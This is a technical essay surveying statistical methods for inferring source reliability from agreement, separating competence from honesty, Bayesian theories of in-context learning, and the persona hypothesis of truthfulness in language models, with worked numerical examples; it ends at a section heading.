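With more questions and unequal sources, agreement does pin down reliability, and the derivation is short. Code yes as +1 and no as −1, and let $G$ be the true answer and $X_i$ the answer from source $i$. Then $X_iG$ is +1 when the source is right and −1 when it is wrong, so its average is

$$\theta_i=p_i-(1-p_i)=2p_i-1$$

This is the source's edge over guessing: 1 if it is always right, 0 if it flips a coin, and −1 if it is always wrong. For two sources, $X_iX_j=(X_iG)(X_jG)$, since $G^2=1$. Their errors are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages:

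$$c_{ij}=E[X_iX_j]=\theta_i\theta_j$$

The left-hand side is simply the share of questions on which the two agree minus the share on which they disagree, and nobody needs the true answers to count it. One pair of sources gives one equation in two unknowns. If two sources agree on 74% of questions, their reliabilities might be 0.9 and 0.8, or one might always be right and the other right 74% of the time. A third source adds one unknown and two equations, and then

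$$\theta_1^2=\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}$$

*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) builds an estimator on this formula. Three sources with reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have edges of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The pairs agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of questions, which gives $c_{12}=0.48$, $c_{13}=0.32$ and $c_{23}=0.24$. The first source's squared edge is then $0.48\times0.32/0.24=0.64$, so its edge is 0.8 and its reliability is 0.9. The same calculation gives squared edges of 0.36 and 0.16 for the other two sources, so their reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.7.

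### The same data with true and false exchanged

The formula gives the square of each edge, so the edge could be positive or negative. Reliabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have edges of −0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, whose products are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. This mirror-image solution swaps true and false for every answer, and it fits any amount of data exactly as well as the original.

Breaking the tie requires an assumption from outside the data. Bonald and Combes require the edges to add up to a positive number, and Gao and Zhou choose the solution with an average reliability above one half. Both rules allow some sources to be usually wrong. The method identifies these sources and reverses their answers, so a source with reliability 0.1 is as useful as one with reliability 0.9.

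But the tie-break can rest on very weak evidence. In one of the hard cases that Bonald and Combes construct for their proof, two sources are reliable, two others are wrong as often as the first two are right, and the rest are barely better than chance. The answers of the first four sources show that there are two opposed camps, but only the answers of the rest indicate which camp is right, and the number of questions needed grows as their combined edge over chance shrinks. A corpus with one coherent body of knowledge and one coherent body of error about the same subjects would look much like this.

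Agreement between sources is more reliable on questions with many possible answers, at least if wrong answers scatter. Suppose two independent sources are each right only 30% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, an answer they agree on is true with probability 16%. If there are ten equally likely wrong answers, they agree on the truth 9% of the time and on the same falsehood 4.9% of the time, so a shared answer is true with probability 65%. Agreement is then evidence of truth even among sources that are mostly wrong. A popular misconception removes this advantage because it leads many sources to the same wrong answer.

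### How many sources and how many questions

Suppose for a moment that we know every source's reliability and want to get the answers right. Gao, Lu and Zhou (2016), in *Exact Exponent in Optimal Rates for Crowdsourcing*, found the exact rate at which errors disappear as sources are added. With $m$ sources of reliability $p$, the error rate of the best possible method falls as $e^{-mI}$, where

$$I=-\ln\left(2\sqrt{p(1-p)}\right)$$

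so an error rate of $\varepsilon$ takes about

$$m>\frac{1}{I}\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

sources. If reliabilities differ, $I$ is the average over the sources. For an error rate of 1%, the formula gives about 53 sources at reliability 0.7 and about 9 at reliability 0.9. The exponent is exact only in the limit of many sources, and for small groups the formula is too cautious. Counting the cases directly shows that a plain majority vote gets below 1% with 31 sources at 0.7 and with 5 at 0.9.

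A majority vote is the best method when all sources are equally reliable, but it can do badly when they are not. Gao and Zhou consider a crowd with a few experts who are always right and many sources who guess. With 100 experts among 10,000 sources, the majority vote is wrong on about 16% of questions, because the guessers sometimes favor the wrong answer by more than 100 votes. But the experts always agree with one another, so a method that estimates each source's reliability can identify them and give them nearly all the weight.

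Estimating reliabilities from agreement alone takes many more questions than estimating them with an answer key. Suppose we want to estimate the reliability of the best of the three sources above to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. This takes about 140 questions with an answer key and about 950 without one. If the other two sources instead have reliabilities of 0.65 and 0.6, which halves their edges, the number needed without an answer key rises to about 16,000.

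Bonald and Combes proved that this steep growth is unavoidable. For a precision of $\varepsilon$ in the edge, the number of questions grows roughly as

$$\frac{1}{\alpha^2a^4\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the chance that a source answers a given question. The quantity $a$ measures how informative the other sources are: for each source, take the best pair among the rest and the geometric mean of the sizes of their edges, and $a$ is the smallest of these values. Halving $a$ multiplies the number of questions by about 16. Sparse answers are costly too, since what counts is the number of questions that two sources have both answered. On the open web, most pairs of sources have hardly any questions in common.

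### Errors that sources share

Everything so far depends on sources making their mistakes independently. Suppose source A has a reliability of 0.6, B copies A word for word, and C works independently with a reliability of 0.9. A and B always agree, so $c_{AB}=1$, and each of them agrees with C on 58% of questions. The formula then gives

$$\theta_A^2=\frac{1\times0.16}{0.16}=1$$

It makes A and B infallible and gives C a reliability of 0.58. This solution fits the data perfectly. It also satisfies both tie-breaking rules, since all the edges are positive.

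If a fourth independent source, D, has reliability 0.9 and agrees with C on 82% of questions, the analyst can tell that the four sources aren't all independent, because no four independent sources could produce these agreement rates. Either B copied a mediocre source, or A and B are always right and C and D share their errors. Both explanations fit the data exactly, so more questions wouldn't help the analyst choose between them, but evidence of copying, such as dates or identical typing errors, could help.

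In general, the model recovers whatever hidden variable makes the sources agree. If a hundred pupils reproduce the same textbook with 90% accuracy, the method will reconstruct the textbook, errors included, and report each pupil's fidelity to it as reliability. Social scientists use closely related models to study the knowledge and beliefs that a group shares. *An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes* (Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder, 2014) describes one such approach, which also treats the answer key as unknown. But a shared belief can be false, and *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers* (Spencer, 2008) examines this problem for juries, survey answers and medical diagnoses. If a judge and a jury believe the same lying witness, they will agree on the wrong verdict, and the model will count their agreement as evidence that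 both are reliable. Shared errors can mislead in the same way when texts repeat a common misconception, or when a transformer is trained on errors that all follow one rule.

Sources can also fail together because they know the same subjects. Gao and Zhou give an example, due to Nihar Shah, with two kinds of question, one common and one rare. Half the sources are right 80% of the time on the common kind and guess on the rare kind, and the other half do the reverse. The method estimates one reliability per source, mostly from the common questions, so on rare questions it gives the most weight to the sources that are guessing. In the setting they analyse, there is at least a 30% chance that the number of mistakes it makes is at least an eighth of the number of rare questions. The error rate of a majority vote, by contrast, falls exponentially as the number of sources grows. A source's reliability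 on everyday facts may be a poor guide to its reliability on a specialised subject.

### Knowledge-Based Trust

*Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015), from Google, is the largest application of these ideas to the web. It scored web pages by the accuracy of the facts they state. Sixteen extraction programs had collected 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion pages, each consisting of a subject, a property and a value, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Dong and colleagues used these facts to estimate the reliability of 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites.

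The programs often misread pages, and these errors were far more common than errors on the pages themselves. If an analyst treats each page-program pair as a separate source, a good page that one program misreads looks unreliable. In a small example by Dong and colleagues, five programs read eight pages and produce 12 votes that Obama's nationality is American and 12 that it is Kenyan. Four of the pages actually give his nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it.

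Their model therefore has two layers. The first estimates what each page states. A program's report is strong evidence for a fact if the program rarely invents facts, and its failure to report a fact is strong evidence against it if the program rarely misses them. For one page, four programs report "USA" and contribute 4.6, 3.9, 2.8 and 0.4 nats, for a total of 11.7, so the page almost certainly states "USA". For another, only the program that contributes 0.4 nats reports "USA", and the total is −9.4.

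The second layer estimates which statements are true, as in the Dawid–Skene model. If each page is right 60% of the time and there are ten possible wrong answers, each page's vote adds $\ln(10\times0.6/0.4)=2.7$ nats to its answer. Four votes for "USA" total 10.8 nats and two for another answer total 5.4, so "USA" has a probability of 99.5%. The algorithm then sets each page's reliability to the average probability that its facts are true, with less weight on facts the page may not have stated. It repeats these steps, starting by default from a reliability of 0.8 for every page, which assumes that sources are mostly right.

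Dong and colleagues checked ten facts by hand from each of 100 websites with scores above 0.9. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. The other 15 failed because their facts were trivial, off topic or misread by the programs; none failed for stating falsehoods. Only 20 of the 85 had a PageRank score (Google's link-based measure of popularity) above 0.5. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for reliability.

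An external answer key still made a large difference. Dong and colleagues used Freebase, a public database of facts, to set the starting reliabilities. This raised the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well the model ranks true facts above false ones, from 0.44 to 0.69. The gain may be somewhat overstated, since Freebase also supplied many of the test labels. Copying between websites remained an unsolved problem because existing methods for detecting it did not yet work for billions of pages.

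### Guesses, mistakes and lies

The 12 high-scoring sites with too few non-trivial facts show that a site can score high on reliability by stating trivial facts. A site about Hindi films, for example, can be right every time by stating only that each film is in Hindi. Pasternack (2012), in *Knowing Who to Trust and What to Believe*, calls the percentage of true claims "extraordinarily misleading at worst" and proposes separate measures of a source's truthfulness, completeness and bias.

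Pasternack and Dan Roth developed this work into Latent Credibility Analysis in 2013, a family of four models that describe how a source comes to make a claim. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014) explains two of them. The simplest resembles the Dawid–Skene model. The second, GuessLCA, allows for sources that don't know the answer and guess in proportion to how many others give each answer. Suppose a source knows the answer half the time and otherwise guesses. If guessers get an easy question right 90% of the time, this source gets it right 95% of the time, so a correct answer hardly distinguishes it from a pure guesser. On a hard question that guessers get right only 10% of the time, the source is right 55% of the time, which makes it 5.5 times as likely as a pure guesser to answer correctly.

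*Probabilistic Graphical Models for Credibility Analysis in Evolving Online Communities* (2017) notes that this family of models also covers mistakes and lies. According to Li and colleagues, a source's reliability in these models can mean the probability that it asserts the truth, that it both knows and asserts the truth, or that it intends to assert the truth. The last is close to honesty, but calling a parameter honesty doesn't ensure that it can be estimated from a list of claims.

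Consider yes-or-no claims from a source whose belief is right with probability $k$ and who reports that belief with probability $h$, and otherwise says the opposite. A claim is true if the source is right and honest, or wrong and dishonest:

$$p=kh+(1-k)(1-h)$$

An expert who is right 90% of the time but reports the belief only 75% of the time makes true claims with probability $0.9\times0.75+0.1\times0.25=0.7$. A less informed but more honest source, right 75% of the time and reporting its belief 90% of the time, also comes to 0.7. In terms of edges, the equation is

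$$2p-1=(2k-1)(2h-1)$$

so competence and honesty multiply, just as two sources' reliabilities do in their rate of agreement. The claims reveal only the product, which is 0.4 here. A perfectly honest source that is right 70% of the time has the same product, and so does a liar with bad information, who is right 10% of the time and reports the belief 25% of the time. If their choices to lie don't depend on the question, all four produce the same pattern of true and false claims, and comparing them with any number of independent sources makes no difference.

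### Motives as evidence about honesty

To separate the two factors, we need an observation that depends on only one of them. We could measure the belief directly, as the MASK benchmark attempts to do by asking a model about the same fact without pressure. We could also find situations in which the source has no reason to lie.

Suppose both sources are completely honest when they have no stake in a question, and know as much about those questions as about the ones where they do. The expert is then right 90% of the time without a stake and 70% of the time with one. The less informed source goes from 75% to 70%. Dividing each source's edge with a stake by its edge without one gives $0.4/0.8=0.5$ for the expert and $0.4/0.5=0.8$ for the other. So when they have a stake, the expert reports its belief 75% of the time and the other source 90% of the time. This result depends on both assumptions.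 If a source knows more about its own business than about other subjects, as is likely, the calculation underestimates its competence on questions where it has a stake and therefore overstates its honesty.

Psychologists have studied how people reason about motives, under the name of vigilance. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* models an adviser who weighs two rewards:

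$$\lambda R_L+(1-\lambda)R_S$$

where $R_L$ is what the listener gains from following the advice, $R_S$ is what the speaker gains, and $\lambda$ is the speaker's benevolence. The adviser tends to recommend whatever makes this sum large, and the listener uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the recommendation.

Suppose half of all credit cards are good for you, and half of all advisers are benevolent, recommending every good card and no bad ones. The other advisers are selfish. They always recommend a card if it pays them a referral bonus, and otherwise toss a coin to decide. A recommended card has a 75% chance of being good without a bonus and a 67% chance with one. If 90% of advisers are benevolent, these chances rise to 95% and 91%, so the bonus matters less.

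In the first of two experiments, 626 people in the United States judged recommendations from a stranger, neighbour, friend or romantic partner who would receive a referral bonus of $0 to $1,000. They also judged similar cases about houses and medicines. They trusted the advice less as the bonus grew, but the drop was smaller for speakers they considered benevolent. The Bayesian model's average predictions correlated with their answers at 0.94 or higher, but a much simpler rule, benevolence minus incentive, did about as well. To distinguish the two explanations, the second experiment, with 555 people, tied the speaker's reward to the listener's, for example by splitting the bonus equally between them. Trust then rose with the size of the bonus, as the Bayesian model predicted, whereas the simple rule predicted that it would fall. Both experiments used imagined situations with stated incentives,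 while a reader of ordinary text often has to guess what the writer stands to gain.

*Common Sense Reasoning about Source Credibility* (Hu and Ho, 2024) models a listener who knows nothing about a source's background and has to infer its knowledge, helpfulness and bias together. The listener first hears the source's opinion on a familiar subject, such as whether broccoli is healthy, and then on an unfamiliar one, such as whether avocado is. The model assumes that knowledge and helpfulness carry over from one subject to the other but bias does not. Hu and Ho have so far tested it only in simulations, where a listener with uniformly good experience of broccoli put more trust in a source that gave it the highest possible rating, while a listener with mixed experience trusted moderate ratings more and extreme ones less. The listener's own experience serves as the answer key, so a listener whose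 experience is unrepresentative will most trust sources that share the same misconception.

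## Mixtures of hidden Markov models: inferring a source inside one prompt

The author-topic model learns from a large collection of documents, and the Dawid–Skene model compares several sources on the same questions. A language model in use has fixed weights and only its prompt to learn from. Yet it can often do a new task after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt, an ability called in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* that the model has already learned many kinds of document in training, and that the examples reveal which kind the prompt belongs to. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023) credit them in *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* with the first Bayesian account of the ability.

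### A hidden concept and a chain of hidden states

A hidden Markov model produces text from a chain of hidden states. At each step the chain moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and the new state produces a token. In a short biography the states might be name, nationality and occupation. The reader sees "Albert Einstein", "German" and "physicist" but not the states that produced them. Word order matters in this model, unlike in the author-topic model.

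Xie and colleagues model each training document as starting from a hidden concept $\theta$, drawn from a prior $p(\theta)$. The concept sets the probabilities of moving between the states of a hidden Markov model, which then generates the whole document. A concept is closer to a type of document than to a person, but the mathematics is the same for anything that stays fixed through a document and shapes its text, including a source.

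A prompt contains $n$ examples of $k$ tokens each, with a delimiter such as a new line after each example, and then a test input that lacks its last token. All the examples share one concept, $\theta^*$. The examples might be "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and the test input "Marie Curie was". A model that has inferred the biography concept should continue with "Polish". But biographies hardly ever go from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the prompt is improbable even under the right concept. Most of the proof is devoted to showing that the model can still infer the concept despite this mismatch.

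### How the wrong concepts lose their weight

Write $S_n$ for the examples and $x$ for the test input. If the network has learned the training distribution exactly, its prediction is the same weighted average as for hidden authors, with each concept's own prediction weighted by the posterior $p(\theta\mid S_n,x)$. Statisticians call this average the posterior predictive distribution. By Bayes' rule, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the true one is

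$$\frac{p(\theta\mid S_n,x)}{p(\theta^*\mid S_n,x)}=\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta^*)}\,e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)},\qquad r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(S_n,x\mid\theta)}{p(S_n,x\mid\theta^*)}$$

If $r_n$ settles at a negative number, each further example multiplies the wrong concept's weight by roughly the same factor below one, so the weight decays exponentially. At −0.5 nats per example, ten examples divide the weight by about 148. Once the weights of all the wrong concepts have vanished, only the $\theta^*$ term remains in the prediction.

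If the examples were independent documents, $r_n$ would settle at minus the KL divergence per example. The joins between examples complicate this, because under the training distribution each example depends on the one before. Xie and colleagues show that each join does only a bounded amount of damage, and that in the limit

$$r_n(\theta)\le-\sum_{j=1}^{k}D_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)+\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

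Here $D_j$ is the average evidence against $\theta$ from the $j$-th token of an example, given the tokens before it. The two error terms measure how unnatural the start of an example may be and how much the concepts may differ at the delimiter.

The limit is negative if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}D_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

and Xie and colleagues call $\theta^*$ distinguishable if this holds for every other concept. Their main theorem states that under distinguishability, as the number of examples grows, the model's most likely next token becomes the one that the true concept favours. No predictor could then have a lower error rate.

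Every example adds a join, so adding examples can't make up for too little evidence in each one, but lengthening them can. Suppose each token supplies 0.4 nats of evidence and each join offsets up to 1.5. Three-token examples supply 1.2 nats each, so the theorem guarantees nothing however many there are. Five-token examples supply 2.0 nats each, which leaves at least 0.5 per example after the join.

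The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is strict. The start term is $\ln(1/c)$, where $c$ is a lower bound on the probability of every starting state under the true concept. With 100 hidden states, $c$ can't exceed 1/100, so the start term is at least 4.6 nats per example, even if the examples begin exactly as training documents do.

Some concepts fail the condition because they generate text too similar to the true concept's. Confusing them with the true concept may do little harm, and Xie and colleagues prove that the remaining error shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/k$ if the text changes smoothly with the concept. The guarantee weakens when a small change in the concept can sharply alter the text at one position. This is a difficulty for a theory of truthfulness, because two medical writers can produce nearly identical articles that differ only in the dose.

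### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the first of Mosteller and Wallace's two steps, learning the sources, has been completed without error. It also assumes that the examples all have the same length and that their number goes to infinity. Delimiters must be recognisable, and their probability must not differ greatly between concepts. The examples must start roughly as text after a delimiter would under $\theta^*$, and the size of the allowed difference depends on the margin between the best answer and the second best. Every state and token must also have a nonzero probability under $\theta^*$, because otherwise a single odd token could rule out the right concept.

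The most important assumption here is well-specification, which means that $\theta^*$ belongs to the family of concepts that generated the training data. The prompt itself may still look unlike that data.

### The GINC experiments

Xie and colleagues tested the account on GINC (Generative In-Context learning dataset), a synthetic corpus of 1,000 documents with about 10 million tokens. Each document comes from one of five equally likely concepts. Each hidden state pairs one of ten entities with one of ten properties, and a fixed table gives the token for each pair. The entity stays the same from one step to the next at least 90% of the time, much as a biography keeps to one person. The concept controls how the properties follow one another.

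They trained transformers of three sizes and an LSTM, an older recurrent design, and then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples of three to ten tokens. The right answer was always the most likely token under the prompt's concept, so a perfect score was possible. With 64 examples of ten tokens, average accuracy over five training runs was:

| Network | Vocabulary of 50 | Vocabulary of 100 | Vocabulary of 150 |
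|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 60.2% | 67.4% | 92.8% |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 81.2% | 84.6% | 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 84.7% | 88.7% | 98.1% |
| LSTM | 95.8% | 95.8% | 99.2% |

Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples, as the theory predicts. A larger vocabulary helps because fewer hidden states share a token, which makes the current state easier to infer.

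The best evidence that the concept structure matters comes from two ablations in which Xie and colleagues removed it from the training data. When all the documents came from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt no longer improved the 4-layer transformer's accuracy. In-context learning also failed when the training data consisted of random transitions, even though the network had seen every possible pair of neighbouring tokens.

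Other results fit the theory less well. With the smallest vocabulary, the LSTM predicted new documents slightly worse than the 16-layer transformer did (a loss of 1.35 against 1.33), yet it was right on 96% of prompts and the transformer on only 85%. Prompts are so unlike the training documents that a network can handle them badly without raising its training loss much. Rearranging the same four examples also changed the 4-layer transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, whereas independent pieces of evidence would add up to the same total in any order. And in a variant with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, perhaps because the format of the prompt interfered.

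*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024) trains new networks on GINC and reports that a learning curve derived from Bayes' rule agrees with what is known about the training distribution. This agreement concerns only the networks' outputs. Determining whether a network holds a Bayesian posterior internally would require examining its internal activity.

Xie and colleagues also ran a small test in which GPT-3 completed passages. Five long examples gave 70.7% accuracy and five short ones gave 69.8%, even though the test passages were short. Repeating the five short examples gave 69.6%, while ten different short ones gave 71.4%. We would expect this pattern if only new text counts as evidence, but the differences are small.

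### How many claims reveal a source's reliability

Xie and colleagues don't discuss reliability, but it can serve as a concept, since it stays fixed through a document and affects what the document says. Suppose that training has made two kinds of source familiar, one right 90% of the time and the other 60%, and that both write in the same way. A true claim adds 0.41 nats in favour of the better source and a false claim takes away 1.39. If the better source is speaking, the average is

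$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}=0.226\text{ nats per claim}$$

Moving from even odds to 19 to 1 takes about 13 claims. If the worse source is speaking, the evidence averages 0.311 nats per claim, so nine or ten claims are enough.

As with the *Federalist* essays, individual passages vary a lot around the average by chance. Two false claims among the 13 are enough to keep the odds below 19 to 1, so only 62% of 13-claim passages by the better source reach those odds, compared with 90% of 25-claim passages.

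These figures assume a reader who always knows whether a claim is true. Suppose instead that the reader is right only 80% of the time, with errors that don't depend on the source. Claims by the better source then look true 74% of the time, and claims by the worse source 56%. The evidence falls to 0.069 nats per claim, and the number of claims needed rises to about 42. A reader who is right 60% of the time needs about 400 claims, and one who can only guess learns nothing about the source. A model must therefore be able to tell true claims from false ones fairly accurately on a subject before it can judge a source's reliability from claims about that subject.

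A low prior adds a fixed amount to the evidence needed. If only 1% of sources are of the better kind, the log-odds start 4.6 nats lower. With perfect verdicts, making that up takes another 20 claims, for a total of about 33. The total rises to about 109 if verdicts are right only 80% of the time.

Claims that both sources would get right don't help identify the source. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, make the same point about examples in a prompt. The pairs Japan–Tokyo and France–Paris fit both "capital" and "largest city", while Australia–Sydney and Turkey–Istanbul fit only "largest city". They asked two Qwen3 models to name the sport associated with a country. Accuracy was 16% and 20% with eight examples that fitted several rules, and 56% and 60% with eight that pointed to a single rule. If three quarters of the claims in a text are ones that any source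 would get right, it takes 52 claims to include the 13 informative ones.

Style usually identifies a source in fewer words than accuracy does, because every word supplies some evidence and the reader doesn't need to know any facts. Suppose two familiar groups of writers differ by an average of 0.02 nats per word, a little over three times what Hamilton's use of *upon* supplied on its own. If the words are independent, about 150 of them are enough to move the reader from even odds to 19 to 1. At 20 words per claim, recognising the more reliable source by its accuracy takes 260 words if every verdict on a claim is right, and 840 if 80% are. The results of Desai and colleagues on anonymous reviews fit this, although the subject of a review presumably helped as well as its style.

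The distinguishability condition isn't met when each example in a prompt is a single claim. Truth then supplies at most 0.311 nats per example, while the start term is at least 0.69 nats even with only two hidden states. So the theorem doesn't guarantee that a list of separate claims reveals reliability, however long the list is. The inference might still work, because the condition is very conservative.

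### Bounds for prompts of finite length

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, removed the need for infinitely many examples. Their result covers mixtures of any kind of distribution, and it allows for a network that has learned the training data imperfectly. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest KL divergence per example between the true task and any other, $T$ the length of an example, and $c_2$ a lower bound on the probability of any token. A constant $c_1$ measures how nearly independent the text on either side of a new line is, with 1 meaning full independence. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the prompt is less than $\epsilon$ times as likely under a wrong task as under the true one if the number of examples is at least

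$$\max\left(\frac{16\,T^2\ln\frac1\delta\,\ln^2\frac1{c_2}}{\Delta^2},\;\frac{2\ln\frac1\epsilon}{\Delta-8\ln\frac{1}{c_1c_2}}\right)$$

The number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the required certainty, but the constants are far from practical. The formula applies only if $\Delta$ exceeds $8\ln\frac{1}{c_1c_2}$. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $c_2$ can't exceed 1/50,000, so each example must supply more than 86 nats. Since $\Delta$ can't exceed $T\ln(1/c_2)$, the first term never falls below 48 examples at 95% confidence, while users of language models often need far fewer.

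Wies and colleagues also prove that the task remains identifiable when the answers in the examples are randomly wrong. One wrong answer can shift the log-odds between two tasks by at most $2\ln(1/c_2)$, which is no more than a quarter of the evidence the theorem requires from each example. This agrees with experiments they cite, in which random answers barely reduced performance. This robustness helps a user who wants the task done well, but it is a problem for inferring reliability, because errors in a prompt formatted like a careful reference work may hardly count as evidence against its reliability.

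Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of In-Context Learning*, obtained a simpler bound by measuring prediction error instead of identification. Suppose that training has been extensive enough to learn the $N$ possible sources, and that a new prompt comes from one of them. The ideal predictor's extra loss over the whole prompt, compared with a predictor that knows the source, equals the information the prompt gives about the source. That can't exceed $\ln N$, so for a prompt of $\tau$ tokens

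$$\text{average extra loss per token}\le\frac{\ln N}{\tau}$$

For two sources, this is the ln 2 limit from the *Federalist* example. For a million sources, the total is at most 13.8 nats, or 0.014 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. The bound holds without a distinguishability condition, because confusing two sources adds nothing to the total while they make the same predictions.

A predictor that treats a 60% reliable source as 90% reliable loses 0.311 nats per checkable claim. The ideal predictor can make this mistake for about 44 claims before it reaches its limit of 13.8 nats. A trained network has no such limit. If one token in 50 determines whether a claim is true, a network that never corrects the mistake loses only 0.006 nats per token. In GINC, a difference of 0.02 in loss was too small to indicate which network handled prompts better, so training on next-word prediction may do little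 to correct a network's estimates of reliability.

Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the error into a part that more training can reduce and a part that only a longer prompt can reduce. They study regression problems in which the hidden quantity is the type of function that generated the data. If the true type has prior probability $\alpha$, the error from not knowing it falls exponentially with the number of examples, and one of its two terms is multiplied by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. For a 1% prior, that factor is 99, the same fixed handicap as in the calculation for claims. In their experiments, a transformer with the GPT-2 architecture closely matched the ideal predictor, and after a few examples it did nearly as well as a predictor that was given the type of function in advance.

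### A source unlike any in training

All of these guarantees assume that the true source has a prior above zero. Tong and colleagues explain that a source with a prior of zero keeps a posterior of zero, however long the prompt is, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood. The ideal predictor can only mix the predictions of sources with priors above zero. The GINC results are consistent with this, since the 4-layer transformer failed on prompts from five concepts absent from its training data.

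Between two wrong candidates, the evidence favours the one closer to the true source in KL divergence, and the other's weight shrinks exponentially as the text gets longer. Suppose a model can represent only sources that are right 90% or 60% of the time, and its prompt contains 100 claims from a new source, of which 75 are true. Starting from even odds, the evidence favours the 60% source by 70 to 1. The model then gives the next claim about a 60% chance of being true, even though 75% of the claims so far were true, and more text of the same kind further increases the weight on the 60% source.

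Style can lead to a worse mistake. Suppose the training data contain careful writers who are right 90% of the time and sloppy writers who are right 60% of the time, and their styles again differ by 0.02 nats per word. A new source writes like the careful group but is right only 60% of the time. Even with perfect verdicts, style adds an average of 0.4 nats of evidence for the careful group per 20-word claim, while accuracy subtracts 0.311. The posterior therefore settles on the careful group, and the model predicts that 90% of the source's claims are true. With verdicts that are right 80% of the time, accuracy subtracts only 0.075 nats, and the model assigns 95% probability to the wrong group after about nine claims.

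Unfamiliar notation is a milder problem than an unfamiliar source. Tong and colleagues gave a large Qwen3 model addition problems in which a multiplication sign always stood for plus. Its predictions were unstable at first but steadied as it saw more examples. When the sign changed at random from one example to the next, its predictions were still erratic with up to 50 examples. A consistent oddity makes the inference harder by a fixed amount, but a new one in every example keeps adding to the difficulty.

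A trained network may also learn a new source from the prompt, not just choose among the sources it saw in training. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes recognising a known way of generating data from learning a new one in the prompt. It describes experiments by Raventós and colleagues in which transformers trained on a few linear functions behaved like a Bayesian choosing among those functions, while transformers trained on many could fit new ones. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) calls the two ideals a memorizing predictor, whose prior covers only the training tasks, and a generalizing predictor, whose prior covers the wider distribution they came from. A generalizing predictor with a uniform prior over reliabilities would give the next claim from the 75% source about a 75% chance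 of being true.

To infer the careful-sounding but inaccurate source, a model would need to represent style and accuracy separately and combine them in new ways. Xie and colleagues suggest a similar split for unseen concepts, dividing a concept into syntax and meaning so that a model can handle pairs that never occurred together. If a model has learned to separate style from accuracy but assigns a prior probability of only 1% to a careful-sounding writer being inaccurate, it needs about 24 claims to reach odds of 19 to 1 that this writer is inaccurate, or 100 if it classifies claims as true or false correctly 80% of the time.

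## The arithmetic agents experiment: do truthful sources form a group?

A source's record on chemistry is evidence about its claims on history only if reliability carries over between subjects. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposed that language models learn in training that it does, by grouping sources that resemble one another. Andreas had argued that a model infers which agent is writing. Joshi and colleagues added a layer above the agent to model truthfulness, much as Clust-LDA had added one to model interests.

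The persona hypothesis, which calls a group of similar sources a persona, has two parts. The first is that language models can group sources by features their texts share. The second is that some sources are more truthful than others and have enough in common, such as a formal tone and frequent citations, for a model to group them together. If both are right, a model whose training data covers some subject only through *Science* can still predict that Wikipedia will be truthful about it.

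As a generative model, this means drawing a group $g$, then a source $s$ from the group, then a text $x$ from the source:

$$p(x)=\sum_g p(g)\sum_s p(s\mid g)\,p(x\mid s)$$

Suppose a source has never written about subject $t$. If $r_{g,t}$ is the reliability of group $g$ on that subject, which the model has learned from the group's other members, then the chance that the source's first claim about it is true is

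$$\sum_g p(g\mid x)\,r_{g,t}$$

where $x$ is what the source has written on other subjects. A model without groups has nothing to put in place of $r_{g,t}$.

### A world of made-up arithmetic

Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on training data in which they controlled every source. Each training text contains a source's name and one equation, which applies an operator to two numbers and gives the result. Every operator has two readings, one labelled true and the other false. For the numbers 23 and 41, the true reading of one operator adds the first digit of 27 (23 + 4) to the first digit of 82 (41 + 41), which gives 10. The false reading adds the last digit of 82 to the first two digits of 23, which gives 25.

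A source that is truthful on an operator uses the true reading with a fixed probability above 0.8, while an untruthful one uses it with a probability below 0.2. Joshi and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next token in these equations.

Joshi and colleagues' first experiment had four sources and between 8 and 20 operators. In one version, sources A and B were truthful on every operator, and C and D on none. In the other, each source was truthful on a different quarter of the operators, so there was no truthful group. The researchers trained a linear probe on the network's activity at the equals sign to predict whether the network's answer would be true. They trained the probe on half the operators and tested it on the other half. The probe did better when there was a truthful group, whatever the number of operators.

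This evidence is weaker than it looks because all four sources appear in both the probe's training data and its test data. When A and B are always truthful, a probe can pass the test by using only the source's name, even if the network has never connected A with B. When there is no truthful group, the name helps little. The probe's results would therefore differ between the two versions even if the network had learned four unrelated sources. A better test would have trained the probe on A and C and tested it on B and D.

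### Sources D to G and the fourth operator

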